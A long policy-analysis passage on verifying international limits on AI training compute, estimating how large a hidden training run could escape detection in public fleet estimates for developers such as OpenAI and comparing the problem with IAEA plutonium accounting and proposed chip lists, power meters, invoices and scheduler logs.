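| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (92 H100-years) | 10²² FLOP (0.9) | More than 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (920) | | |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP (92,000) | 10²⁵ FLOP (920) | About 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP (92,000) | 10²⁵ FLOP (920) | About 1,000 H100s |

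The H100-year figures assume 35% model FLOP utilization (MFU). Miotti would also ban clusters above about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would ban those above about 100,000. Both state their limits in FLOP per second, which the table converts to H100s at the chip's rated 16-bit speed.

The strictest ban's threshold is a thousandth of the most lenient one's. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it is a little below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. They say nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. They would rather limit what models can do, but see no way to predict that before training. The technical body in their proposal could change the thresholds later, and *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower its limit as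 algorithms improve.

They set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. By their count, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it might limit how much people can improve them.

That limit may still be too high to cover an important run. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took about 17 H100-years. Together, the two runs would have exceeded 10²³ FLOP only if the chips averaged more than 19% MFU, near the top of the higher range that Denain and Wu assume. DeepSeek could probably have trained R1 from its existing base model without breaking the ban, although it would have had to report the work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts disagree about whether a threshold should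 count this later training at all.

The limit of 16 H100s comes from a similar calculation. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need about a week to do 10²² FLOP and two years to do 10²⁴, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit arithmetic at 35% of the rated 16-bit speed, it would need three weeks and nearly six years. Few hobbyists own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect most people. The researchers considered a lower limit but expect small clusters to be hard to find.

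Baker and colleagues chose a much larger minimum for their verification methods, partly so that inspectors wouldn't intrude on smaller work. The methods cover uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. For example, 3,000 H100s running for three months would supply 750 H100-years, or about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 35% MFU, just under the EU threshold.

The size of the site also matters if the developer hides the chips as well as the run. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e, if nobody has tried to conceal them. Smaller sites use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. One satellite-image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

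A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e, at that limit, could do a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about a month at 35% MFU, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run in eleven months. With distributed training, two sites of 5,000 chips each, a size Scher and Thiergart give as an example, might do the same training while each stayed too small to stand out.

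## Is the error larger than the hidden run?

For the biggest developers it is, by a wide margin. OpenAI in 2025 makes a good test case because outsiders know more about its fleet than about most. With smooth growth between the year-end estimates from Epoch AI, the fleet's average size that year was

> (1,740,000 − 384,000) ÷ ln(1,740,000 ÷ 384,000) ≈ 897,000 H100e

so it could supply about 897,000 H100-years. A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the former US reporting line, takes about 9,200 H100-years at 35% MFU, or 1.0% of that capacity.

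The ends of Epoch AI's interval lie 28% below and 26% above the median, or about 27% on average:

> Error: 0.27 × 897,000 ≈ 242,000 H100-years
>
> Error ÷ run: 242,000 ÷ 9,200 ≈ 26

The error is as large as 26 hidden runs. If the estimate is 27% too low, OpenAI could have done all 26 runs without leaving any residual. If it is 27% too high, an outsider finds a residual the size of 26 runs when there may be no hidden runs. A run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is 0.1% of the year's capacity, so the error is more than 260 times as large. Even a run the size of Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) is about 5% of capacity, or a fifth of the error.

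The same calculation for Anthropic gives about 564,000 H100-years in 2025, with an error of about 37%, or 209,000 H100-years. That error equals the compute of 23 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### How much do the assumptions matter?

The 27% error is for Epoch AI's estimate on a single date, but the calculation applies it to a whole year. This is reasonable if the errors at the start and end of the year have the same causes. They probably do, because the main doubt is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer to IT power or facility power, and the answer is probably the same for both dates. If the two errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the error in the yearly average would be about 20%, or 19 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

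The growth path matters almost as much. If OpenAI added the same number of chips every month, its average fleet was 1.06 million H100e instead of 897,000. The difference of 165,000 H100-years, or 18 runs, comes entirely from how an outsider estimates the fleet's size between two dates.

The calculation also leaves out idle time. Overestimating OpenAI's utilization by five percentage points would add about 45,000 H100-years to the error, nearly five times the compute of the hidden run. The error is many times larger than the run under any of these choices, though the exact ratio varies.

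### Why count in chip-time?

When compute is counted in H100-years, uncertainty about MFU affects only the size of the hidden run, not the fleet's capacity. Even at 14% MFU, the error in OpenAI's total is more than ten times as large as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Measured in FLOP, the run is exactly 10²⁶, but the outsider has to multiply the whole fleet's chip-time by a guess at MFU. If the true MFU is 20% and the outsider assumes 25%, the estimate of the fleet's useful FLOP is 25% too high, an excess equal to the work of about 224,000 H100-years. If the outsider works in chip-time instead, the same mistake only reduces the estimated size of the run from 16,000 H100-years to 12,800.

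Inspectors inside a data center would face a similar problem. Baker and colleagues describe a method that counts the chip-hours a data center used and subtracts the chip-hours its declared jobs should have needed. If the declarations are in FLOP, the inspector has to assume an MFU to convert them to chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a high one, so that a developer can't hide work by being more efficient than expected.

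Assuming high efficiency penalizes honest but inefficient developers, because their extra chip-hours look unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector could help such a developer become more efficient, perhaps with compensation.

### How large must a run be to stand out?

An outsider with a residual has to decide when to raise an alarm. Suppose the declarations are complete and truthful except for any hidden run, and the outsider has already allowed for idle time. With no hidden run, the residual should average zero, but errors will spread it along a bell curve with a standard deviation of sigma times the size of the fleet.

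If the outsider raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, there will be a false alarm 5% of the time. A hidden run moves the whole curve upward. To push 95% of the curve above the alarm line, the run has to move its middle another 1.645 standard deviations past the line:

> smallest run caught = (1.645 + 1.645) × sigma × fleet ≈ 3.3 × sigma × fleet

A 90% interval is also about 3.3 standard deviations wide, so the smallest run that this test reliably detects is as large as the full width of the published interval.

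For OpenAI, sigma is about 0.17, based on the published interval. A hidden run would therefore have to use 56% of the fleet's yearly capacity for the test to detect it. That is 502,000 H100-years, or the equivalent of 55 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Errors this large behave more like ratios than fixed amounts. On a ratio scale, a hidden run would have to be about 75% as large as all the computing OpenAI declared, or 43% of the true total, to be detected. On either scale, the test works only if OpenAI hides about half of its computing.

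The table gives the chance that each hidden project would set off the alarm if sigma is 17%. The last column gives the sigma an outsider would need to catch each project 95% of the time. The FLOP rows assume 35% MFU.

| Hidden project | H100-years | Share of OpenAI's 2025 capacity | Chance of an alarm | Sigma needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 920 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.03% |
| A month of reinforcement learning at Beam's largest scale | 2,200 | 0.2% | 5.1% | 0.07% |
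| Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 9,200 | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 46,000 | 5.1% | 9% | 1.6% |
| A large research program for a 10²⁶ run | 95,000 | 10.6% | 15% | 3.2% |

The alarm goes off 5.7% of the time when a 10²⁶ run is hidden and 5% of the time when nothing is hidden, so it is almost useless for catching a run of that size. To catch that run reliably, sigma would have to fall from 17% to about 0.3%, a 55-fold reduction.

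Even an outsider who accepted catching a hidden run only half the time would still need it to be 28% of the fleet, or 27 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Allowing more false alarms would also make smaller runs detectable. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, checking five developers every quarter means 20 tests a year, so an outsider should expect about one false accusation a year even if every developer is honest.

### Nuclear inspectors have the same problem

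The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites and has tried for decades to detect small losses from large flows. Its hardest cases include reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The operator of such a plant keeps accounts much like a bank's, and inspectors check some of the entries:

> material unaccounted for = starting stock + inputs − removals − measured final stock

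This is the same kind of subtraction as the residual, and the result is rarely exactly zero even when nothing has been stolen. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, list the usual reasons. Plutonium powder sticks to equipment and collects in cracks and corners, some material ends up in scrap and waste that is hard to measure, and the measurements are inexact. Theft would produce the same number. Inspectors who announce a possible theft may well raise a false alarm, but if they wait until they are sure, the warning may come too late.

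The IAEA calls the amount of nuclear material that is too much to lose a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg for plutonium (*Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). Its inspections aim to establish that nobody has diverted that much from a plant between one stock-taking and the next. The IAEA's outside advisers recommended at least a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5% of the time.

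Kuperman and colleagues applied the 95% and 5% version of this standard to a plant that processes 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, assuming the plutonium measurements are uncertain by 1%. The smallest loss the accounts could be expected to reveal was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

That figure fits the 3.3-sigma rule. Dividing 246 kg by 3.29 gives a standard deviation of about 75 kg, which is 1% of roughly 7.5 tonnes, a plausible amount of plutonium for that much fuel. The comparison with OpenAI then looks like this:

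| | Large reprocessing plant | OpenAI's fleet in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly total | About 7.5 tonnes of plutonium | 897,000 H100-years |
| Amount worth catching | 8 kg | 920 H100-years (10²⁵ FLOP) |
| As a share of the total | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Sigma | 1% | 17% |
| Smallest loss the test catches | 246 kg | 502,000 H100-years |
| That loss ÷ the amount worth catching | 31 | 545 |

One bomb's worth of plutonium, 8 kg, is about the same share of the plant's yearly total as a training run at the EU threshold is of OpenAI's yearly compute. By the same arithmetic, the plant's yearly accounts would trigger an alarm over a loss of that size only about 6% of the time.

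The table also shows that if outsiders could estimate OpenAI's total compute with nuclear-grade precision, a sigma of 1%, they could reliably catch a hidden run of about 30,000 H100-years, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They would still miss a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The 246 kg is a calculation for a typical large plant, not an actual loss. Kuperman and colleagues are critics of the IAEA, but their 1% uncertainty is the agency's own figure from 2001. They note that a well-known 1990 paper by Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the same 1%, so the uncertainty had apparently not improved in a decade. They also report that large amounts of material have repeatedly gone unaccounted for at plants inspected to this standard.

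The IAEA has dealt with the problem partly by lowering its target. According to Kuperman and colleagues, it acknowledged it couldn't meet the 90% to 95% standard for a significant quantity and adopted a goal based on what its instruments could detect. The equivalent for compute would be to admit that the accounts can reveal hidden chips only if a developer hides about half its fleet.

The agency also relies on seals and cameras, which can show that a tank has stayed closed without anyone having to measure its contents. They can't cover everything in a plant full of pipes, valves and pumps, so Kuperman and colleagues consider them a useful addition to better accounts but not a substitute. They also worry that frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore the alarms or switch the detectors off.

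### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear plant's accounts start from measurements that operators make by weighing and sampling the material inside the plant, and inspectors have a legal right to check some of the results. Estimates of OpenAI's total compute start from a blog post that gives three numbers to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. The gap between 1% and 17% therefore comes mostly from a difference in access.

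Plutonium also doesn't disappear, so if 20 kg is missing from the accounts, the operator can take the plant apart to see whether it is still in the equipment. Compute leaves much less behind, and unless someone kept a record, nobody can establish today whether a chip sat idle last March or was training a secret model. An investigator who finds an unexplained residual may never be able to resolve it.

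In another way, compute should be easier to account for than nuclear material. The IAEA distinguishes between material in item form, such as fuel rods that inspectors can identify one by one, and in bulk form, such as liquid or powder. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable* calls plants that process bulk material the hardest to safeguard. AI chips are items, so an inspector who could enter every building could count them without measurement error. But the count would give only the size of the fleet, and detecting a hidden run also requires knowing what the chips did.

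The amount worth catching is much less settled for compute than for plutonium. Experts dispute the 8 kg figure too. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a bomb needs 1 to 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, depending on its yield and the builder's skill. But the thresholds in proposed bans on training runs span a much wider range, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability also falls every year as algorithms improve, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little.

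The timing also differs. The IAEA aims to detect an abrupt diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, partly because turning plutonium oxide into bomb parts might take only one to three weeks. Epoch AI published its estimates of developers' fleets for the end of 2025 in September 2026, at least eight months later. A developer could have finished a hidden run and started using the model long before anyone did the subtraction.

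### When can outsiders catch the run?

A hidden run of a given size takes up a larger share of a smaller fleet. Setting the run equal to 3.3 × sigma × fleet gives the largest fleet in which the test still works:

> crossover fleet = run ÷ (3.3 × sigma)

For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and a sigma of 17%, the crossover is at a total of about 16,000 H100-years. Below that, the hidden run is more than half of the developer's total compute, so the developer can't hide it in the accounts. The ratio version of the test gives a crossover of about 21,000 H100-years.

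| Sigma | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (OpenAI) | 1,600 | 16,000 | 82,000 |
| 9% (SpaceXAI) | 3,100 | 31,000 | 155,000 |
| 2% (CoreWeave) | 14,000 | 140,000 | 700,000 |
| 1% (a reprocessing plant) | 28,000 | 280,000 | 1.4 million |
| 0.3% | 93,000 | 930,000 | 4.7 million |

The crossover fleets are in H100-years and assume 35% MFU. At the end of 2025, all five developers in Epoch AI's table had fleets too large for the first row to help. With the best public estimate of a large fleet, the one for CoreWeave, outsiders could just about detect a hidden run the size of Grok 4 over a year if they also knew exactly how busy the chips were.

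For smaller developers, the error can be smaller than the hidden run. Z.ai's reported research spending bought between 8,200 and 16,400 H100-years, depending on the price of compute. If that is a 90% range, the smallest run the test could reliably catch is about 8,300 H100-years, so it would reveal a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 10²⁵ FLOP. There is usually less evidence than this for small companies, though.

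A run of the same size also becomes harder to find each year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP was about 4% of OpenAI's capacity in 2024 and 1% in 2025. Baker and colleagues write in an appendix that a small fraction of all AI compute could fall within verification's margin of error, especially when inspectors rely on sensors such as power meters that require approximate analysis. In their view, how practical a limit is to verify depends on both its absolute size and its size relative to total compute.

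Baker and colleagues conclude from this that sensors outside the chips are most useful when a relatively small fraction of undeclared compute doesn't matter much, which is probably early in the life of an agreement. Later, chips will be more plentiful and dangerous models will need fewer of them. The researchers are describing inspectors with meters inside the data centers, and an outsider working from press reports has a much larger margin of error.

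A developer could also split a violation between declared and undeclared chips, so that each part is small enough to pass its own check. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

A hidden run would be easier to detect if it were done faster. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP done in one month needs about 110,000 H100e, or 12% of OpenAI's average fleet in 2025. If outsiders had monthly estimates and declarations, with the same 17% sigma, the chance of an alarm would rise from about 6% to 18%. For a run the size of Grok 4 done in two months, the chance would be about 57%.

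But the developer can choose to spread the work over a year, and outsiders don't have monthly figures. Nuclear inspectors have also considered shorter accounting periods. Miller showed that weekly stock-taking could reveal the abrupt loss of a single significant quantity, but according to Kuperman and colleagues, taking stock of a large plant takes about a week.

### The total as a ceiling

An estimate of total compute can be useful without any subtraction, because the total is an upper bound on the size of any run, hidden or declared. A 27% error matters much less here, since the limits governments have proposed are often ten times apart.

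An outsider can get a safe ceiling on the size of a hidden run by taking the top of the range for the fleet and a high MFU. The top of OpenAI's range for 2025 is about 1.13 million H100-years, which gives 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 55% MFU. OpenAI almost certainly didn't do a larger run that year, even if it used all its chips for a single run. The median fleet gives 1.5 × 10²⁸, so the error hardly changes the conclusion. But the ceiling isn't very informative, because it is nearly 40 times the size of Grok 4's run.

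Ceilings are more informative for smaller developers. At the top of its range, Z.ai's research spending bought 16,400 H100-years, or about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 55% MFU. That rules out a training run that year with as much compute as Grok 4's, but not one of 10²⁶ FLOP.

A ceiling on compute is reliable only if the total leaves nothing out. Missing chips can make the conclusion false, while overcounting chips only weakens it by setting the ceiling too high. Any chips that Z.ai owned would raise its ceiling, as would any smuggled ones. A longer training period would also raise it, since a developer could do twice as much computation in two years as in one on the same chips.

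Governments could also limit a developer's total compute. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on the chips a developer may own is easier to verify than a rule about how it uses them. The inspector needs a declaration of the developer's chips and some assurance that it isn't hiding others, but doesn't have to check training runs.

Epoch AI's interval for the chips that OpenAI owned or rented at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. If a cap on those chips had been 1 million H100e, outsiders could have said with some confidence that OpenAI was over it, because the whole interval is above the cap. If the cap had been 1.5 million, they couldn't have told from this estimate whether OpenAI was over it.

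## What would make the error small enough?

To reliably catch a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a fleet the size of OpenAI's in 2025, an outsider would need a sigma of about 0.3%. The public estimates have a sigma of about 17%, and better guesses about prices or cooling won't reduce it nearly enough. Developers and their suppliers already hold much better records, such as chip lists, power readings, cloud invoices and job logs. Each of these removes a different error, so an outsider would need several of them.

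### A list of every chip

The owner of a data center can list its AI chips by serial number and rack. Chipmakers and server builders have records of what they shipped, so an inspector could compare the list with those records. An accurate list would replace the guesses about prices, chip types and deployment lag that go into outside estimates.

The main risk is that the list omits some chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year at 35% MFU occupies about 9,200 H100e, which is about 3,600 GB200s, or 50 racks of 72. For a fleet like OpenAI's, the list would have to cover more than 99% of the chips to reveal a run of that size.

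The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips almost immediately with current technology. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work adds that this would take physical access and a detailed agreement between countries.

Inspectors wouldn't need to check every rack. If a share *p* of the racks in a building is missing from the list, the chance that a random sample of *n* racks includes at least one of them is

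> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of racks are missing from the list, a random sample of 300 racks will include at least one of them 95% of the time. Inspectors would have to pick racks on the floor and look them up in the list, because starting from the list would only confirm that the listed chips exist. Sampling known buildings can't reveal an undeclared one, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden sites as a separate task.

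The list should also record the day each chip went into service. Two smooth growth paths between OpenAI's year-end fleets differed by 165,000 H100-years of capacity. Quarterly counts would shrink the difference to about 11,000, and monthly counts to about 1,200. But real fleets grow in jumps. If a building with 278,000 H100e, like the second phase of Colossus 2, opened a month earlier than an outsider thought, the outsider's estimate would be 23,000 H100-years too low, enough for two and a half runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

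With those dates, a chip list could bring the error in a fleet's capacity below 1%. But if utilization could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, the chip-time used would still have a sigma of about 12%. For Google, the list also wouldn't show how many of the chips DeepMind gets.

Baker and colleagues think companies would mind sharing lists of data centers less than sharing details of how they use their chips, which could expose their models and algorithms. Such a list could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

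### Metered power

Electricity companies measure large customers' use very accurately because they bill for it. The main American standard for such meters, ANSI C12.20, has accuracy classes of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%. A large site's meter usually reads current and voltage through transformers that scale them down, and these add errors of their own. With a 0.2% meter and transformers good to 0.3% each, the combined error is about

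> √(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.5%

The utility knows a site's total energy use to within about half a percent, but that total includes cooling. Only the data center's operator can measure IT power separately.

An exact figure for IT power would lower the sigma in the hand calculation of OpenAI's fleet only from 16% to 14%. It would settle whether the 1.9 GW means IT power or facility power, but IT overhead and chip mix would remain uncertain. Knowing the chip types as well would bring the sigma down to about 9%.

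Meters closer to the chips give a smaller error because less of the power they measure goes to other equipment and has to be subtracted. Baker and colleagues point out that a few standard meters can cover a whole data center, while measuring every chip precisely might mean redesigning the servers and adding thousands of devices. As a compromise, they suggest metering the units that distribute power to each server.

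Even a perfect power meter wouldn't be enough to determine how much computing the chips did. According to Baker and colleagues, there is no simple way to calculate a chip's rate of computation, even from physical measurements. The energy per operation depends on the number format, how much data the chip fetches from memory and its clock speed. Raising the clock speed increases power use proportionally more than it increases the operation rate.

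*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements of Nvidia A100s to calculate how much undeclared work could go undetected when a machine's power readings are available and its number format has been checked. The result is between 0.41 and 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, or 0.059 times under the most favorable assumptions. If the 0.059 figure held for OpenAI's 2025 fleet, the undeclared work could reach about 53,000 H100-years, or nearly six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

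Power meters are better at showing when chips were busy. In the Brookhaven tests, an idle server drew less than half as much power as one running even the lightest training job, so a meter on each server could give a fair count of the hours it was busy. The number of meters would be manageable, because a million H100e of GB200s fit in about 5,500 racks. The count would be rougher for servers that handle customer requests, since they are often only partly busy.

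### Cloud invoices

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and rented AI chips are normally billed by the chip-hour. An itemized invoice would normally show which chips a developer rented, for how long and at what price. An outsider who saw it wouldn't have to guess the price, and guessing it caused the largest error in the spending estimate for Anthropic. The cloud company has its own copy, so a developer couldn't change the numbers on its own.

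A spending total from audited accounts is much less useful because it doesn't give the hourly price. Even if the total is exact, the fleet estimate has a sigma of about 16% with Epoch AI's price range for Anthropic.

Auditors also accept errors that are too small to mislead investors. Suppose an auditor missed a 1% error in Anthropic's $7.3 billion compute bill for 2025. At $2 per H100e-hour, that $73 million would pay for about 4,200 H100-years, or nearly half the compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

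Itemized invoices could bring the error for rented chips below 1%. They don't cover chips the developer owns, and they don't help with a lab like Google DeepMind that runs on its parent company's hardware. Like any bill, they also don't show how heavily the chips were used.

### Scheduler logs

A scheduler is the software that assigns chips to jobs. Its logs show when each job started and stopped and how many chips it had, so they can replace the guess about utilization. They are probably the most precise of the four records, but they come from the developer, so an outsider who relies on them is mostly reading a more detailed version of the developer's declaration.

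Inspectors therefore need other evidence to check the logs. Chip lists and server meters can show whether the total hours are plausible. Inspectors could check what a job did by running part of it again and comparing the results. Scher and Thiergart note that this requires a data center both sides trust not to leak the developer's code, which they call "a tall order".

Logging FLOP instead of chip-hours brings back the problem of converting between the two. The log also needs a definition of which operations count, because training software often recalculates intermediate results to avoid storing them, so the chips do more operations than the model's mathematics requires. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could limit how many extra operations a developer may claim. The limit would discourage recalculation, a common way of saving memory, and make training less efficient.

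*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware features that could report how much compute a training run used and where the chips were. Baker and colleagues think features built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But they warn that insecure chips may need replacing, and that countries may not trust the companies that make them.

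### How far each record gets

The table applies the earlier hand calculation for OpenAI to the amount of chip-time in use. Every row except the last assumes utilization is between 60% and 90%.

| What the outsider knows | Who holds the information | Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Public estimates only | Anyone | 20% |
| Exact IT power | Data center operators | 18% |
| Exact IT power and chip types | Data center operators | 15% |
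| A dated chip list or itemized invoices | Cloud companies | 12% |
| A dated chip list and checked scheduler logs | Cloud companies and the developer | Possibly under 1% |

Only the last row comes close to the 0.3% needed. If the chip list and the logs each have an error of 0.5%, the combined sigma is 0.7%, and the smallest hidden run the test can reliably catch is about 21,000 H100-years. That is more compute than two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP use.

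Another way to reduce the error is to exclude some chips from the estimate. Scher and Thiergart describe limiting how fast a group of chips can exchange data with the rest of the data center. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to each other and a slow link to everything else. They could still answer customers, because sending text takes little data, but they would be very inefficient at joining a large training run. If OpenAI restricted half of its fleet this way, the error in the rest would be about half as large in H100-years, far short of the 55-fold improvement needed.

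### Comparing a site with itself

An outsider can avoid some errors by watching one site over time. If the estimate of watts per chip is 20% too high, it is probably 20% too high every month, so the ratio of metered energy to declared chip-hours can reveal a change even though neither gives an accurate chip count. Constant errors in IT overhead and PUE cancel in the same way.

For example, suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, with 80,000 training models and 20,000 idle. If 9,200 of the idle chips start training, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over a year, the site's IT power would rise by about 8%, based on the Brookhaven figures. If the declared chip-hours stay the same, the rise should be noticeable on a good meter.

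A new hidden run stands out only if everything else stays the same. Cooling needs more power in summer, so facility power has to be compared with the same month a year earlier. Chip speed can also vary with the time of day. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that throughput varied by 1% to 2% over the day while it trained Llama 3. A change in declared jobs can matter much more, since the Brookhaven server drew far more power when training a language model than when training an image classifier. The method also detects only changes, so it would miss a hidden run that was already under way when the comparison began.

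Growth brings the cancelled errors back. If an estimator's conversion factor is too high by a fraction *b*, then

> error in the estimated change = b × (later fleet − earlier fleet)

A constant bias causes no error in the estimated change if the fleet stays the same size. But OpenAI's fleet grew from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100e during 2025, so a constant 20% bias would cause an error of 271,000 H100e in the estimated change over the year, or 78% of the error in the year-end total. Monthly comparisons would reduce the error to about 2.4% of the fleet, which is still eight times too large to detect a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

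The conversion factor may change too, because new buildings usually contain newer chips. Self-comparison therefore works best for a finished building whose chips are not replaced, and worst for a developer that keeps opening new buildings.

### What developers have to report now

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the right information about training runs. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document each model's training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, and must provide this information to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept training compute estimates within 30% of the true figure.

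A 30% error on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 2,800 H100-years, which is small compared with the error in OpenAI's total. The larger problem is that the documentation covers individual models, so it doesn't give the size of the developer's fleet or account for all the time its chips spent on other work.

Separate EU rules on energy efficiency require owners of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report that power and their energy use each year. The reports go to a European database that publishes only aggregated figures. Regulators can therefore see the difference between IT power and total power, but the reports come from the building's owner, who may have many tenants. The rules also don't cover the largest AI data centers discussed so far, which are in the United States.

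American state laws require less. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so these companies need at least a rough count. The law requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to disclose their total compute. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incidents.

President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with enough access could check a company's compute records, but promising to have an auditor doesn't oblige the company to report its compute.

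### Would an accurate total be enough?

Researchers disagree about whether accounting for nearly all known chips would prevent a dangerous covert project.

Scher makes the optimistic case in *Preventing covert ASI development in countries within our agreement* (2025), a post for MIRI about its proposed ban on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). Scher thinks inspectors could find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, and inspectors could install cameras there and count components at each stage of production. Scher guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape detection, but admits that "nobody knows". Scher expects the number to fall as hidden chips wear out, and thinks they probably wouldn't be enough for a serious attempt to build superintelligence.

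At 35% MFU, 500,000 H100e could complete a training run of more than 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, over ten times the size of Grok 4's. Even 10,000 H100e could reach Scher and colleagues' proposed ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three days. Scher's optimism therefore depends on a serious project needing far more than the banned amount, or on inspectors finding the project by other means. The proposal would also restrict AI research, partly because chip limits can't stop all of it. Scher cites early research suggesting that about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide.

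Others expect a secret project to have more compute. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100e for a secret project's compute, before allowing for the chance of detection. That is three times Scher's upper guess and close to OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Part of the difference from Scher's guess may come from timing, since Plan A lets the world's total compute keep growing.

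Ordinary computers probably wouldn't add much to the leak. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), also published by MIRI, argues that measures such as a model's training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, can't prevent covert development. They reveal little about whether a company reported every model, had it approved before using it, or kept it away from banned uses. A developer could break any of these rules without using more compute than it declared.

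Cankaya therefore wants evidence of every forward pass, meaning each time a model processes data. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic between machines and give inspectors only a hash of it, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. The developer would keep the full records. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random, and the developer would have to feed the matching records into a sealed computer that reveals only an agreed answer, such as whether the job followed the rules. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The proposal is still a working draft, and it depends on guards and inspections to check that nobody has tampered with the equipment.

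A reader replying to Cankaya's draft defends coarser signals as an early warning, since a warning doesn't have to prove what a job did. That seems a reasonable use for totals, as long as the error is small enough that the warning doesn't go off all the time.

The two approaches also cover different gaps. Checking every forward pass on monitored chips won't reveal chips that inspectors never found, and a complete count of chips doesn't show whether a declared job was what the developer said. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a developer that wants to cheat will target the check it is most likely to get past.

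Outsiders can't use either approach. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries acting alone can see only the broad shape of each other's investments in compute and power. They think nobody can yet verify rules about data center computations, but that a few years of serious work on special monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides trust could make it possible. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic about totals. It lists the amount of compute and its split between training and inference among the things people could verify now or in the near future. The two positions are compatible if inspectors get access, because counting chips is much easier than checking what the chips calculate.

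Inspectors with good access will still find discrepancies they can't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the site more closely and, if necessary, demand more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, inspectors could require the developer to switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Cankaya wants both sides to agree on such steps before anything goes wrong. Cheating becomes safer if developers can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every software bug as a violation.
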